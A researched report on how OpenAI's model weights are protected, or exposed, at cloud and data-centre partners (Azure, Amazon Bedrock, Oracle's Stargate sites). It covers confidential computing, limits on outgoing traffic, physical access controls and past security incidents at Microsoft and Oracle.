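In mid-2024 RAND judged that confidential computing could greatly improve weight security but wasn't ready for production. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) described a design that was still in development. Not all accelerators fully supported confidential computing, and the features for sharing encrypted memory with them weren't well established. In the meantime, Anthropic would rely on its computing providers to secure the buildings and the hypervisor, so it still trusted the hosts' staff to some degree.

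Commercial services have since appeared. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that Google's cloud supports confidential virtual machines with Nvidia's H100, a GPU from the generation before Blackwell. Google Cloud also describes work with Apple to run Private Cloud Compute, Apple's privacy-protecting AI service, on Google's machines. The AI company Cohere says in its *Confidential Computing Primer* that it sells a hosted model service that uses an independent company's attestation checks. These services mainly advertise protection for customers' data. The same hardware can protect weights, but only if the developer also keeps the decryption key and every other copy of the weights away from the host.

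The speed penalty has become fairly small for inference. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4 to 8 percent loss of throughput on the H100, and the loss shrank with longer inputs and more simultaneous requests. *EnclaveX* (2026) found a similar pattern on the H200, an upgraded version of that chip.

Asad and Grunseid tested Nvidia's newer B200 by running models on the same server with protection on and off. Inference lost about 1 to 3 percent of its throughput when they had configured the software well. With standard software the loss could reach 30 to 40 percent. Most of the difference came from how the server sends work to the GPU. Each instruction passes through an encrypted channel, which adds a delay of about 12 microseconds:

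added time per step = number of instructions × 12 microseconds

In one test, the server sent about 185 instructions for every step of generating text. That added roughly 2.2 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5, and throughput fell by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens (pieces of text) per second. Sending the instructions together removes most of the delay. Handling more users in each step also helps, because they share the same fixed delay.

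The remaining slowdown comes mainly from encrypting traffic between GPUs. Training produces a lot of this traffic, and it lost 10 to 13 percent of its speed on eight GPUs. Loading the weights is also much slower. In one comparison, data moved from the server to the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes per second with protection and 51.6 without. This delays the model's start but doesn't slow its answers once the weights are loaded.

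Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, so their best figures deserve some caution. They assumed the protection worked and did not measure the overhead of attestation or of traffic between servers, which could matter for a model too large for one machine. Even so, the loss of speed is now a weak reason to leave inference unprotected on the newest chips.

A developer can check that a chip is in confidential mode, but has no widely accepted standard for judging the security of everything around it. Guo and Tomlinson found in July 2026 that AI data centers still lacked established security standards and best practices of their own.

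### How long a copy takes

If a host's employee did get the decrypted weights, he would still have to get them out of the building. Sending them over the network takes time, because the files are very large. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. On a connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second:

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000,000 bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

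At 100 megabits per second the same copy takes about 22 hours.

OpenAI does not publish the sizes of its closed models, so a trillion is only an illustration, though published models suggest it is a reasonable one. Asad and Grunseid tested Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model, in a format that uses one byte per weight, so its 397 billion weights take up about 0.4 terabytes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models of 2025 at between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters.

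| Model size, at one byte per weight | 1 gigabit per second | 100 megabits per second | 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 397 billion weights | 53 minutes | 8.8 hours | 37 days |
| 1 trillion weights | 2.2 hours | 22 hours | 93 days |
| 3 trillion weights | 6.7 hours | 2.8 days | 278 days |

These times assume a steady connection that carries nothing else. Storing each weight in half a byte, as some formats do, would halve them.

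A limit on outgoing traffic can lengthen a theft from hours to months, which gives security staff more time to notice it. Inference can tolerate a strict limit because its normal output is small. In the busiest test that Asad and Grunseid ran on a 229-billion-weight model, a server with eight GPUs produced about 6,000 tokens per second without protection. At roughly four bytes of text per token, that is 0.2 megabits per second. Copying a terabyte at that speed would take about 16 months.

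However, the limit has to apply close to the weights. A thousand such servers would need about 200 megabits per second for their normal answers. If one employee could use the whole building's allowance, they could send out a terabyte in less than 12 hours.

Research and training are harder to restrict because they move far more data. Some experts RAND consulted considered traffic limits extremely useful and practical, while others considered them ineffective and very disruptive. Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit on the connection out of any enclosure that contains the most sensitive weights, with staff moving larger files on encrypted drives. They acknowledge that this could prevent anyone from training one model across several sites.

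### The building, backups and old drives

A host also needs rules about who enters the server rooms and what they bring, because limits on network traffic don't stop someone from leaving with a drive.

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to resist the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. It calls for controlled entry chambers and two-person integrity, where nobody works alone near the protected machines. Under the draft, staff would need the highest of five levels of vetting to enter without an escort. The draft thanks OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, among its contributors, but that doesn't show that OpenAI or its hosts follow it.

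At its second-highest security level, RAND recommends a ban on devices near the weights and a detailed record of everyone who enters. The highest level adds supervision for everyone and regular inspections of equipment. In 2024, OpenAI called for two-person rules and a ban on bringing storage devices in or out.

Under a two-person rule, a dishonest technician needs either an accomplice or an inattentive colleague. RAND points out that even a loyal employee might help a foreign intelligence service that pretends to be someone else and invents a harmless or admirable reason for its request. A second person has a chance to question that request. The rule does nothing about an engineer who logs in from home, so the host also needs the system itself to require a second person's approval.

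Backups can undo much of this protection. A host may copy its storage to another building, where different administrators and technicians have access. If the weights are unencrypted there, or their key is easier to use, a thief can steal the backup instead of the better-protected original. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that insecure backups may defeat confidential computing, which protects the weights only while the model is running. The developer therefore needs a record of every copy and as much control over each copy's key as over the original's.

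The last people to handle the weights may be the technicians who replace failed drives or a contractor that disposes of them. If the host has stored only encrypted files, a discarded drive is unreadable without the key, and deleting every copy of the key should make the drive permanently unreadable. But a server can accidentally write decrypted data to a drive, for example in a crash report that includes part of its memory. It is therefore safer to destroy drives before they leave the site, with two people present and a record of each serial number.

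## Azure and Amazon Bedrock: clouds that run OpenAI's models

Microsoft and Amazon publish rules about what their own engineers can access. They wrote most of these rules to tell business customers who can read their prompts, not who can read the model's weights. The weights are customer data when OpenAI rents machines from a cloud company, because OpenAI is the customer. But when Microsoft or Amazon sells access to an OpenAI model, the customer is the business using the model, so a promise to protect "customer data" may not cover the weights.

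### OpenAI as a tenant on Azure

In June 2024 OpenAI described the research environment where it kept unreleased weights. It rented the machines from Microsoft and used Kubernetes, a program that distributes work across many computers, to run its experiments on them. The controls it listed imply that a researcher who needed a weights file went through roughly these steps:

1. The researcher requested access through an OpenAI program called AccessManager, and more than one person had to approve.
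2. The researcher signed in through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. It checked whether the login looked suspicious and issued a token, a digital pass that other programs accept.
3. The researcher connected to OpenAI's environment through a VPN, an encrypted private connection.
4. Azure's storage service checked the researcher's identity and permissions, then released the file over a private link that avoided the public internet.
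5. OpenAI's network rules stopped machines in the environment from sending anything to internet addresses outside an approved list.

OpenAI decided who got access and where data could go, while Microsoft ran the identity service, the storage service and the physical machines. OpenAI's researchers and developers requested access through AccessManager. A Microsoft engineer repairing the storage service presumably wouldn't have used it, since Microsoft has its own procedures for such work.

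Who held the encryption keys is less clear. OpenAI wrote that it used "key management services" for passwords and similar secrets, but it did not name the provider or mention the keys to the weights. Azure encrypts stored files by default with keys that Microsoft manages, though customers can use their own. If OpenAI relied on the default, Microsoft had both the encrypted weights and the means to decrypt them. If OpenAI used its own key but stored it in Microsoft's key service, that key would have protected the weights from Microsoft much less than one stored elsewhere.

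In its description, OpenAI doesn't mention Customer Lockbox, an Azure feature that lets a customer approve or refuse a Microsoft engineer's request to access its data during a repair. OpenAI also introduced its list of protections for weights with "may include", so some of them may not have been in use. An outside consultancy had tried to break into the environment at OpenAI's request, but OpenAI did not publish the results.

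### How much of this still applies

The 2024 description dates from when OpenAI did nearly all its work on Azure. Microsoft's early contract required OpenAI to use Azure for training and inference, according to Built In's *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Global AI Infrastructure*. In February 2025 OpenAI had to stagger the launch of GPT-4.5 because, its chief executive said, the company had run out of GPUs. It then negotiated the freedom to buy computing power elsewhere. Later that year Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it claim new OpenAI work before a competitor could, as Foley notes.

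By March 2026 OpenAI was expanding its training and inference across several clouds, according to Data Center Frontier's *OpenAI and the Rise of the Multi-Cloud AI Factory* (2026). In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, named Microsoft, Amazon's cloud company, Oracle and CoreWeave (which rents out GPUs) among OpenAI's suppliers.

OpenAI hasn't left Azure. Foley reports that OpenAI committed to spend $250 billion there and accounted for 45 percent of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders around the end of 2025. OpenAI's share comes to about $281 billion. NVIDIA has also described a large cluster of its GB300 chips that Microsoft built for OpenAI.

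OpenAI is therefore almost certainly still a tenant on Azure, and probably a larger one than in 2024. These figures don't separate research from serving users, so we can't use them to tell how many unreleased weights are on Azure. We also can't tell from the announcements whether Entra ID still controls access to those weights. A company whose staff work in several clouds has a reason to manage identities and keys outside all of them, but we can only guess whether OpenAI has done so.

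### Microsoft as the operator

Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models to its customers through a service called Foundry. Microsoft writes in its data-privacy documentation that it hosts these models in its Azure environment and that they don't interact with any service OpenAI operates. In a post on its security blog, Microsoft adds that the service runs entirely on Microsoft's servers, in ordinary Azure virtual machines, with "no runtime connections to the model providers".

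This documentation is much better evidence that Microsoft has the weights than anything in the licence announcements. If Microsoft's machines answer questions without contacting OpenAI, they must contain a working copy of every OpenAI model that the service offers. Microsoft therefore holds the weights in practice as well as by contract, at least for released models. The documentation doesn't show whether Microsoft also has the models that OpenAI keeps for internal use.

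OpenAI's staff can't enter this environment, which the blog post describes as having "no access to or from the model provider, including close partners like OpenAI". This keeps customers' prompts away from OpenAI, but it also means OpenAI can't log in and see which Microsoft employee has opened a weights file. OpenAI would have to rely on reports from Microsoft, or on inspection rights in a contract that the public hasn't seen.

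Microsoft describes one way its employees get access, which is through reviews of suspected misuse. Automated systems flag prompts and answers that may break the rules, and a human reviewer may then look at them. The reviewer must be an authorized Microsoft employee, work from a specially secured computer, look up individual requests by their ID numbers, and get temporary approval from a team manager. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewer must also be located there.

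That procedure is fairly strict, but it applies to text. The documentation comes closest to addressing weights when it describes fine-tuned models, which customers create by training a model further on their own examples. Microsoft reserves each fine-tuned model for the customer who made it and encrypts it at rest "when not deployed for inferencing". Neither the documentation nor the blog post explains which engineers can open the original OpenAI model's weights, who approves their requests, or who controls the keys.

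The documentation gives some idea of how widely the weights have spread. With a "Global" deployment, Microsoft may process a customer's prompt in any region of the world where the model is deployed. Each of those regions needs its own copy of the weights, with its own buildings, drives and technicians.

Microsoft examines the weights of its most prominent models directly, scanning for hidden malicious code and checking the layers and tensors (the arrays of numbers that make up the weights) for signs of tampering. The blog post doesn't specify whether these models include OpenAI's. The scans are meant to protect customers from dangerous models and wouldn't stop an employee from stealing weights.

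Foundry's documentation also doesn't cover everyone at Microsoft who may work with the models. Engineers who build Copilot, or who may have used an OpenAI model to train Microsoft's own models, could have different permissions.

### Amazon's agreement with OpenAI

Amazon began by renting computing power to OpenAI, which agreed in November 2025 to pay Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud company, $38 billion over seven years. In February 2026 the two companies announced a larger arrangement. OpenAI planned to buy 2 gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, according to Foley. AWS also became the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents.

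When OpenAI rents these machines for its own work, its weights are customer data. The machines use the Nitro System, which combines special hardware with a pared-down hypervisor. AWS writes that, by design, no one at the company has any way to get into a customer's running Nitro machine. Amazon also lists model weights by name among the data that the operator of AI infrastructure "must have no ability to access". The Microsoft documents contain no comparable statement.

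NCC Group, an independent security company, has validated Nitro's design. Its review is useful evidence of how the system should behave, but it can't establish that every machine follows the design. Nitro also protects only running machines, so it still matters who has the keys to stored files. On Trainium, OpenAI can't use the confidential mode built into Nvidia's GPUs, so it relies more on the protections Amazon has built.

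### Amazon Bedrock

AWS sells access to models from many developers through its Bedrock service. On 28 April 2026, one day after OpenAI and Microsoft amended their agreement, AWS announced a preview of OpenAI's models on Bedrock (*Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)*). GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 followed in AWS's commercial and government clouds, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI models now available on Amazon Web Services*. By September, customers could use GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's flagship, according to Infobae's *GPT-6 Astra de OpenAI ya está disponible en Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

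AWS itself runs the OpenAI models on Amazon Bedrock. OpenAI's help page for developers, *Responses API support on Amazon Bedrock*, describes the service as "provided and operated by AWS" and separate from OpenAI's own. A customer's request doesn't pass through OpenAI's API.

AWS's *Data protection* explains how a developer's model gets onto Bedrock. AWS divides its cloud into Regions, each a group of data centers in one area. In every Region that offers Bedrock, there is one "Model Deployment Account" per developer, a container for the developer's software and the permissions attached to it. The Bedrock team owns and operates this account, and the developer can't enter it. After the developer delivers a model, AWS makes a "deep copy" of the inference and training software in the account.

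AWS wrote this description for Bedrock's suppliers in general. If it applies to OpenAI, and nothing suggests an exception, OpenAI delivers its weights to Amazon, which runs its own copy. Amazon would then hold OpenAI's weights as well as host them, though its legal rights to them may be much narrower than Microsoft's. The public documents describing Bedrock don't include Amazon's contract with OpenAI, so it is unclear from them whether Amazon may study the weights, train them further or keep them after the partnership ends.

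The number of copies has also grown. OpenAI's developer guide lists GPT-6 Astra in Oregon and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in Virginia through one of Bedrock's two connection points. The other lets customers send requests for Sol and Luna to a worldwide pool of machines, which suggests that Amazon now has copies outside the United States.

At re:Invent, AWS's annual conference, OpenAI announced that eligible customers could use GPT-6 Cyber on Bedrock to find exploitable flaws in their own software. OpenAI can limit who uses such a model, but to offer it on Bedrock, it has to trust Amazon with a copy of the weights that can run without OpenAI's customer checks.

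### What "zero operator access" covers

Bedrock runs on an inference system called Mantle, which Amazon says it designed for "zero operator access". According to AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, AWS operators cannot sign in to the machines or read customers' prompts and answers. AWS left out the usual tools for controlling a machine remotely, and staff instead manage the system through automated programs with limited functions. Mantle accepts new inference software only after checking that it carries an approved signature.

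AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* states that the "Mantle" and "Runtime" connection points use the same underlying system and that all Bedrock models benefit from the zero operator access design. OpenAI's guide lists the two separately and describes zero operator access only for Mantle, so a customer could reasonably conclude that Runtime lacks it.

AWS defines the term by what happens to customer data, here prompts and answers. But an engineer who can't sign in to a machine can't copy its weights that way either. AWS also says that the parts of Mantle that handle weights use attestation. In AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, security chief Amy Herzog claims "industry-leading" protection for model weights but doesn't explain how it works.

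There are still several ways in which someone at Amazon might reach the weights:

- The design covers the machines that run the models. AWS doesn't explain who can read the copies in storage, or how it protects a model between OpenAI's delivery and its arrival on those machines.
- Someone has to write, approve and sign the software that Mantle accepts, and attestation can't catch harmful code in an approved program.
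- AWS does not describe OpenAI as checking the attestation or controlling the key to the weights. If AWS does both, Amazon is vouching for Amazon.
- AWS's account of Mantle doesn't mention encryption of the accelerators' memory, which would make it harder for a technician with physical access to read the weights.

AWS makes exceptions even for customer data. If it detects apparent images of child sexual abuse, it may move them out of the protected environment for review. According to an earlier version of OpenAI's guide, AWS also keeps suspicious traffic for some models for up to 30 days for automated checks. Some developers also require human review as a condition of offering their models, and AWS's *Data retention* describes a mode in which Amazon's staff do that review. "Zero" therefore describes access to particular machines, and Amazon can still choose to move data off them.

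The two companies' roles compare as follows:

| | OpenAI rents from Microsoft | Microsoft sells OpenAI's models | OpenAI rents from Amazon | Amazon sells OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the machines | Microsoft | Microsoft | AWS | AWS |
| Can OpenAI's staff log in? | Yes | No | Yes, as tenant | No |
| Who controls logins | OpenAI, using Microsoft's Entra ID (2024) | Microsoft | Not public | AWS |
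| Who has the keys to the weights | Not public | Probably Microsoft | Not public | Probably AWS |
| Public promise that bears on the host's staff and the weights | None in these documents | None in these documents | No access to running machines | No sign-in to machines that run models |

Amazon has made more specific promises than Microsoft. Microsoft may have equally strict internal rules, and it has little need to publish them because its customers never handle the weights. But outsiders have less information by which to judge Microsoft, which has a public record of failures in the kind of system that OpenAI relied on.

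### The stolen signing key

The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and industry experts, described the most serious of these failures in April 2024. It involved the tokens that Microsoft's services accept as proof of identity. Microsoft signs each token with a secret key, and its services check the signature before letting the user in. Anyone with the key can therefore forge a token for someone else's account without knowing the password.

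In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into Microsoft's email service using a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Because of a flaw in Microsoft's software, the service also accepted the key for business and government accounts. The hackers got into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department. The State Department noticed the intrusion and told Microsoft.

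Microsoft should have retired the key in 2021. It had been replacing such keys by hand, but stopped after the process caused a major outage, and it had no alert for old keys that were still active. Microsoft never established how the hackers obtained the key. In September 2023 the company suggested that a crash report had carried it from a protected network to a less protected one. Six months later it acknowledged that it had never found a crash report containing the key.

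The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable, that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate, and that other cloud companies had controls Microsoft lacked. At a congressional hearing in June 2024, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted responsibility for every issue the board raised. Microsoft had already begun a company-wide security program, the Secure Future Initiative, and it tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. It moved its signing keys into dedicated security hardware that replaces them automatically, and later began running the signing process under confidential computing.

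If hackers had been able to forge tokens for Azure storage in the same way, they could have impersonated an OpenAI researcher with permission to read weights, without persuading anyone to approve a new request. OpenAI's own controls would still have made the theft harder, because the hackers would have had to choose someone whose temporary permission was still valid and reach the storage from inside OpenAI's private network. The confirmed 2023 intrusions involved email, and Microsoft disputed outside researchers' suggestion that the key could have given access to many other services.

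Russian state hackers also got into Microsoft's corporate email in late 2023, starting with an old test account that lacked multifactor authentication. They used what they found to reach some of the company's source code and internal systems.

### Engineers in China

A different weakness became public in July 2025, when the news organization ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. The rules required people with access to the department's sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents, so Microsoft used "digital escorts", workers in the United States with security clearances. An engineer in China explained what needed fixing and supplied the commands, and an escort entered them into the government system.

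ProPublica found that many escorts knew far less about the technology than the engineers they supervised, and some doubted they could recognize a harmful command. This is a problem for any rule that requires a second person. An escort who can't understand a command can do little more than copy it, and a manager approving temporary access to weights might also struggle to understand an engineer's explanation.

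Microsoft replied that the engineers had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and that it had told the government about the arrangement. Within days of the report, Microsoft stopped using teams in China to support the Defense Department's cloud. The department then also ended the practice, sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern and called for an outside audit.

Microsoft's announcement concerned its government customers. It did not address the commercial Azure service, which also runs OpenAI's models, or disclose where the engineers who maintain that service's machines work.

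No public account of the stolen key, the Russian intrusion or the escort program reports that anyone obtained OpenAI's weights. This is only modestly reassuring, because the review board was investigating stolen email and ProPublica was examining support for government systems. Neither set out to check whether anyone had taken a copy of a model.

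## Oracle and the Stargate data centers

Oracle has a simpler relationship with OpenAI's models than Microsoft or Amazon does, because it mainly rents OpenAI whole machines, on which OpenAI runs its own models. But at the first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, Oracle leases its data centers from Crusoe, on a campus that belongs to Lancium. Any weights there are therefore close to the employees of at least three companies besides OpenAI.

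### Who controls what at Abilene

Lancium provides the land. According to the trade directory Baxtel, the site is leased from Lancium and OpenAI owns no real estate there. Lancium's staff have no obvious reason to enter a server room.

Crusoe, which started out using waste natural gas to power computers, constructs the buildings. Crusoe (2025) announced a $15 billion joint venture with two investment firms, Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure, to pay for eight of them, with a total capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. The investors presumably never go near the servers, but Crusoe's workforce is much closer to them. About 3,000 people worked on the site each day in May 2025, and Crusoe expected nearly 5,000 during the second phase. Many of them would still be doing construction work when the first two data centers began running models.

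Crusoe also designed the cooling system, which pipes liquid directly to the chips, so someone repairing a leak may have to work at the rack. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* reported that winter weather disrupted the cooling equipment and took several buildings offline for days. In such an emergency, a host may want to bring in many contractors quickly and have little time to check them. It is unclear whether Crusoe or Oracle employs the people who maintain the cooling once a building is running.

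Oracle supplies the servers and the cloud software. OpenAI wrote in July 2025 that Oracle had begun delivering racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips in June. Oracle operates the facilities as part of its cloud, Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (OCI), according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026). It therefore probably employs most of the people outside OpenAI who could access the machines. OpenAI decides which training and inference jobs run on them.

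The contracts also form a chain. Oracle is reportedly Crusoe's direct customer, and OpenAI is Oracle's customer, according to Baxtel's *Crusoe*. OpenAI may therefore have no contract with Crusoe, whose workers are in the building, and would then have to rely on Oracle to impose rules on them. Oracle originally planned to sublease the site to Microsoft, which would have provided it to OpenAI, according to Raffetto in the trade site Construction Owners.

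| Layer | Company | What its staff could probably reach |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Lancium | The grounds |
| Buildings, power and cooling | Crusoe, with its investors' money | Construction areas; perhaps cooling equipment next to running servers |
| Servers | Oracle | The machines, their drives and cables; remote restarts and built-in software |
| Cloud software | Oracle | The network, and any Oracle storage and key services that OpenAI uses |
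| Training and inference | OpenAI | Decrypted weights, subject to OpenAI's own controls |

### What is in operation

By September 2025, OpenAI had described Abilene as "up and running" on Oracle's cloud. Two of the eight buildings were complete in March 2026. Crusoe originally planned to power up the other six in mid-2026, and Tom's Hardware repeated that date, but the Associated Press gave the end of the year in *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026), carried by WTOP News.

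The evidence for late 2026 is thin. In the summer, Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion* still counted the campus as active construction. Baxtel's entry, whose history of the site runs to September, describes a fully operational facility with expansion in progress and some cancelled phases. This suggests more than two buildings are now running, but the entry doesn't give a number, so the safe figure is at least two.

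OpenAI and Oracle had considered leasing an extra 600 megawatts, and only that part was cancelled. Microsoft then agreed to take two new buildings next door. Crusoe is developing both sites, but Microsoft's buildings aren't part of OpenAI's project. Microsoft could run OpenAI's models there under its own licence, though WTOP News doesn't report what it plans to run.

Even one building could contain a lot of copies of a model. Crusoe wrote that each would run up to 50,000 "NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s". An NVL72 is a whole rack of 72 GPUs, and 50,000 racks would need far more power than the site has, so Crusoe almost certainly meant 50,000 GPUs:

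50,000 GPUs ÷ 72 GPUs per rack ≈ 694 racks

If each rack ran its own copy of a model to serve users, one building would have nearly 700 decrypted copies in memory at once. The actual number depends on the size of the models and on how much of the building OpenAI uses for training, which takes many racks for a single model.

### Renting whole machines

OpenAI has not announced which of Oracle's products it uses at Abilene. Oracle offers GB200 machines as "bare metal" instances, and OpenAI probably uses these, because a company that takes over entire buildings has little reason to rent anything else. In a paper on its cloud's security, Oracle (2024) defines bare metal instances as physical servers dedicated to one customer.

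Oracle hosts OpenAI's weights without holding them, at least when OpenAI uses bare metal servers. OpenAI installs the operating system on these servers, decides who may log in, loads the weights and deletes them when it has finished. Oracle's staff don't need to open the weights file to do their jobs, and Oracle needs no licence to the model. On Amazon Bedrock, by contrast, AWS runs the copy and OpenAI's staff can't log in.

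Renting the whole server also removes one of the easier routes to the weights, the host's hypervisor. Oracle advertises that it "installs zero software", including hypervisors and management agents, on bare metal instances. If so, an Oracle engineer has no account on the running server and no program there that could read its memory.

In return, OpenAI takes on more of the security work. Oracle's *Security Overview* makes the customer responsible for the entire software stack on a bare metal server, including updates and configuration. Oracle's security team watches for intruders in Oracle's services but does not monitor threats inside a customer's rented environment. If someone used a stolen OpenAI login to copy weights at Abilene, OpenAI would be responsible for detecting it.

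CoinGape reported that Oracle's cloud carried some of OpenAI's models, so Oracle may also offer them as a managed service. Oracle could run such a service on its own copy of the models or pass requests to OpenAI. It would hold the weights only in the first case, and CoinGape did not make clear which arrangement applied.

### What Oracle's staff could still reach

Oracle claims in its *Security Overview* that customers can work in an environment "fully isolated from other tenants and from Oracle staff". Its more detailed paper describes several systems that its staff still run beneath the customer's software.

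The first is the network that controls the servers' management processors. Oracle uses it to restart machines, reinstall their firmware (the built-in software) and configure their connections. The network accepts commands only from a restricted area where Oracle runs its core services. Employees need explicit permission to enter that area, and Oracle logs and reviews their access.

Restarting a server would interrupt OpenAI's work but would not give anyone the weights, because it would clear the GPUs' memory. Malicious firmware is a more serious threat. Oracle wipes and reinstalls firmware whenever a server passes from one customer to another, so that the previous customer can't leave a hidden program behind. That doesn't protect OpenAI from Oracle itself, which chooses the firmware to install. An attacker inside Oracle would have to get a malicious version past colleagues and into that process.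 This would be difficult to do, but also difficult for OpenAI to detect.

The weights may be easier to reach in storage. Developers regularly save partly trained weights in files called checkpoints so that they can restart a long training run after a failure. If OpenAI keeps these files in Oracle's storage services, Oracle encrypts them by default. But Oracle also runs its key management service in the same restricted area as one of its storage services, so default encryption would do little to stop an administrator with permission to use both. OpenAI has not said publicly whether it encrypts the files with its own key before storing them.

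Oracle takes sole responsibility for the physical security of the server rooms. It puts racks behind floor-to-ceiling barriers, installs cameras, requires two forms of identification at the door and grants access only for as long as a job takes. Failed drives go into a locked bin in the same hall until Oracle demagnetizes and shreds them. Oracle's paper does not mention bans on working alone near the servers or bringing in storage devices, both of which OpenAI called for in 2024. Oracle runs background checks on its own employees where the law allows, but the paper does not describe equivalent checks for the staff of a landlord such as Crusoe.

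Confidential computing could close some of these gaps, but the version Oracle advertises for bare metal works only on selected servers with AMD processors, and the GB200 racks at Abilene use Nvidia's Grace processors. The GPUs' own protection may not be enough because, as Thiergart and colleagues noted, it depends on the main processor. OpenAI and Oracle could have arranged something else privately.

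On certain systems that Oracle manages for a customer, its operators have what Oracle calls "complete, unrestrained access" to every component, including full administrator rights over the hypervisor. Oracle sells some customers a service called Operator Access Control, which lets them approve, record and cut off its engineers' sessions. However, Oracle (2026) lists only three products that support the service, and bare metal GPU servers aren't among them. The service also covers only engineers who type commands, not Oracle's automated tools.

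These documents describe Oracle's standard cloud, and Oracle's security paper includes a disclaimer that it is not part of any contract. A customer as large as OpenAI could have negotiated stricter terms for Abilene, such as the right to approve individual technicians or inspect the access logs, but neither company has announced any.

### Which sites have weights

OpenAI announced in July 2025 that it had begun "early training and inference workloads" at Abilene to advance its next-generation research. Those workloads would have required at least a temporary copy of the weights at the site.

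That wording suggests that the copies at Abilene included unreleased research models as well as models available to anyone through ChatGPT. A thief would generally gain more from an unreleased model, because nobody outside OpenAI could otherwise use it. But "early" workloads can be small experiments, and OpenAI didn't name any models. It is also unclear how long any copy stays there. OpenAI could load a model for one job and then erase it, or keep a set of models permanently in Oracle's storage.

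An announced or unfinished site doesn't necessarily hold any weights. OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank chose five more American sites in September 2025, and by March 2026 OpenAI had more than half a dozen under development. These include sites in Wisconsin, near Detroit and in New Mexico. In *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, the research group Epoch AI listed the New Mexico data center as still under construction in September 2026. Epoch AI describes the chips there as owned by Oracle and used by OpenAI, so once the site opens, Oracle's staff will probably have much the same access as at Abilene.

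Oracle is involved in these projects partly because it has better credit than OpenAI. OpenAI spent much of 2025 trying to build its own data centers, but lenders offered better terms when a more creditworthy company such as Oracle signed the lease, according to a report by The Information summarized in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*. OpenAI's borrowing costs are therefore part of the reason that other companies employ the people working near its weights.

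The planned campus in Milam County, Texas, divides the work differently. SB Energy, a SoftBank company in which OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million, will build and operate it. OpenAI controls the design, including the rack layout and GPU connections. That should make it easier to build in the physical barriers and limits on outgoing traffic that are hard to add later. But SB Energy's technicians will still work for a partner rather than OpenAI, and the announced division of work doesn't cover who will maintain the servers.

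Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* that OpenAI has since leased a campus from the same landlord with more than eight times Abilene's planned capacity. A direct lease could let OpenAI set rules for the landlord's staff without going through Oracle. The lease doesn't show that any machines are running on the campus.

Other American companies also supply OpenAI with computing power:

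- CoreWeave's part of the partnership involves training, according to Data Centre Magazine's *OpenAI and Oracle to Build 4.5GW AI Data Centre Capacity*. If OpenAI trains models there, CoreWeave's machines contain weights, possibly of unreleased models. The article doesn't identify a site or describe the access of CoreWeave's staff.
- Google will need copies of the OpenAI models it plans to sell if it runs them on its own machines. Its position would then resemble Amazon's more than Oracle's.
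- Cerebras, which makes unusually large AI chips, agreed in January 2026 to supply OpenAI with capacity for inference. The agreement alone doesn't establish which models' weights those chips will hold.

### Sites abroad

OpenAI announced Stargate projects in the United Arab Emirates in May 2025 and in Norway that July. Under the original plans, the Emirati company G42 would build the Abu Dhabi site, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. The data-center company Nscale would develop the Norwegian site with Aker, an industrial group. These plans don't show whether either site has received any weights or whether the same companies are still involved.

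In its security paper for OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI set a general limit on what it will run abroad, acknowledging that some advanced models may pose risks "incompatible with certain deployment environments". It judges those risks under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, and promised to evaluate them before each deployment of a new model.

The paper does not specify which countries, models or levels of capability would lead OpenAI to refuse. OpenAI could therefore keep its promise whether it kept its strongest models out of Abu Dhabi or decided after a review that they may run there. The promise concerns deployment, which usually means offering a finished model to users. It is less clear whether OpenAI would review a site before training a model there, although training would put unfinished weights on the machines.

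OpenAI's pledge to approve everyone with access to its models and American export rules would both apply to these projects. The new sites may change little for models already on sale, because Microsoft and Amazon appear to run copies of those outside the United States. The sites would matter more if OpenAI used them for unreleased models.

### Oracle's security incidents in 2025

On 21 March 2025, someone calling themselves rose87168 offered Oracle customers' data for sale on a criminal forum. The hacker claimed to have taken six million records, including encrypted passwords and security keys, from login servers for Oracle's cloud, and listed more than 140,000 affected customers. Oracle said the same day that "there has been no breach of Oracle Cloud."

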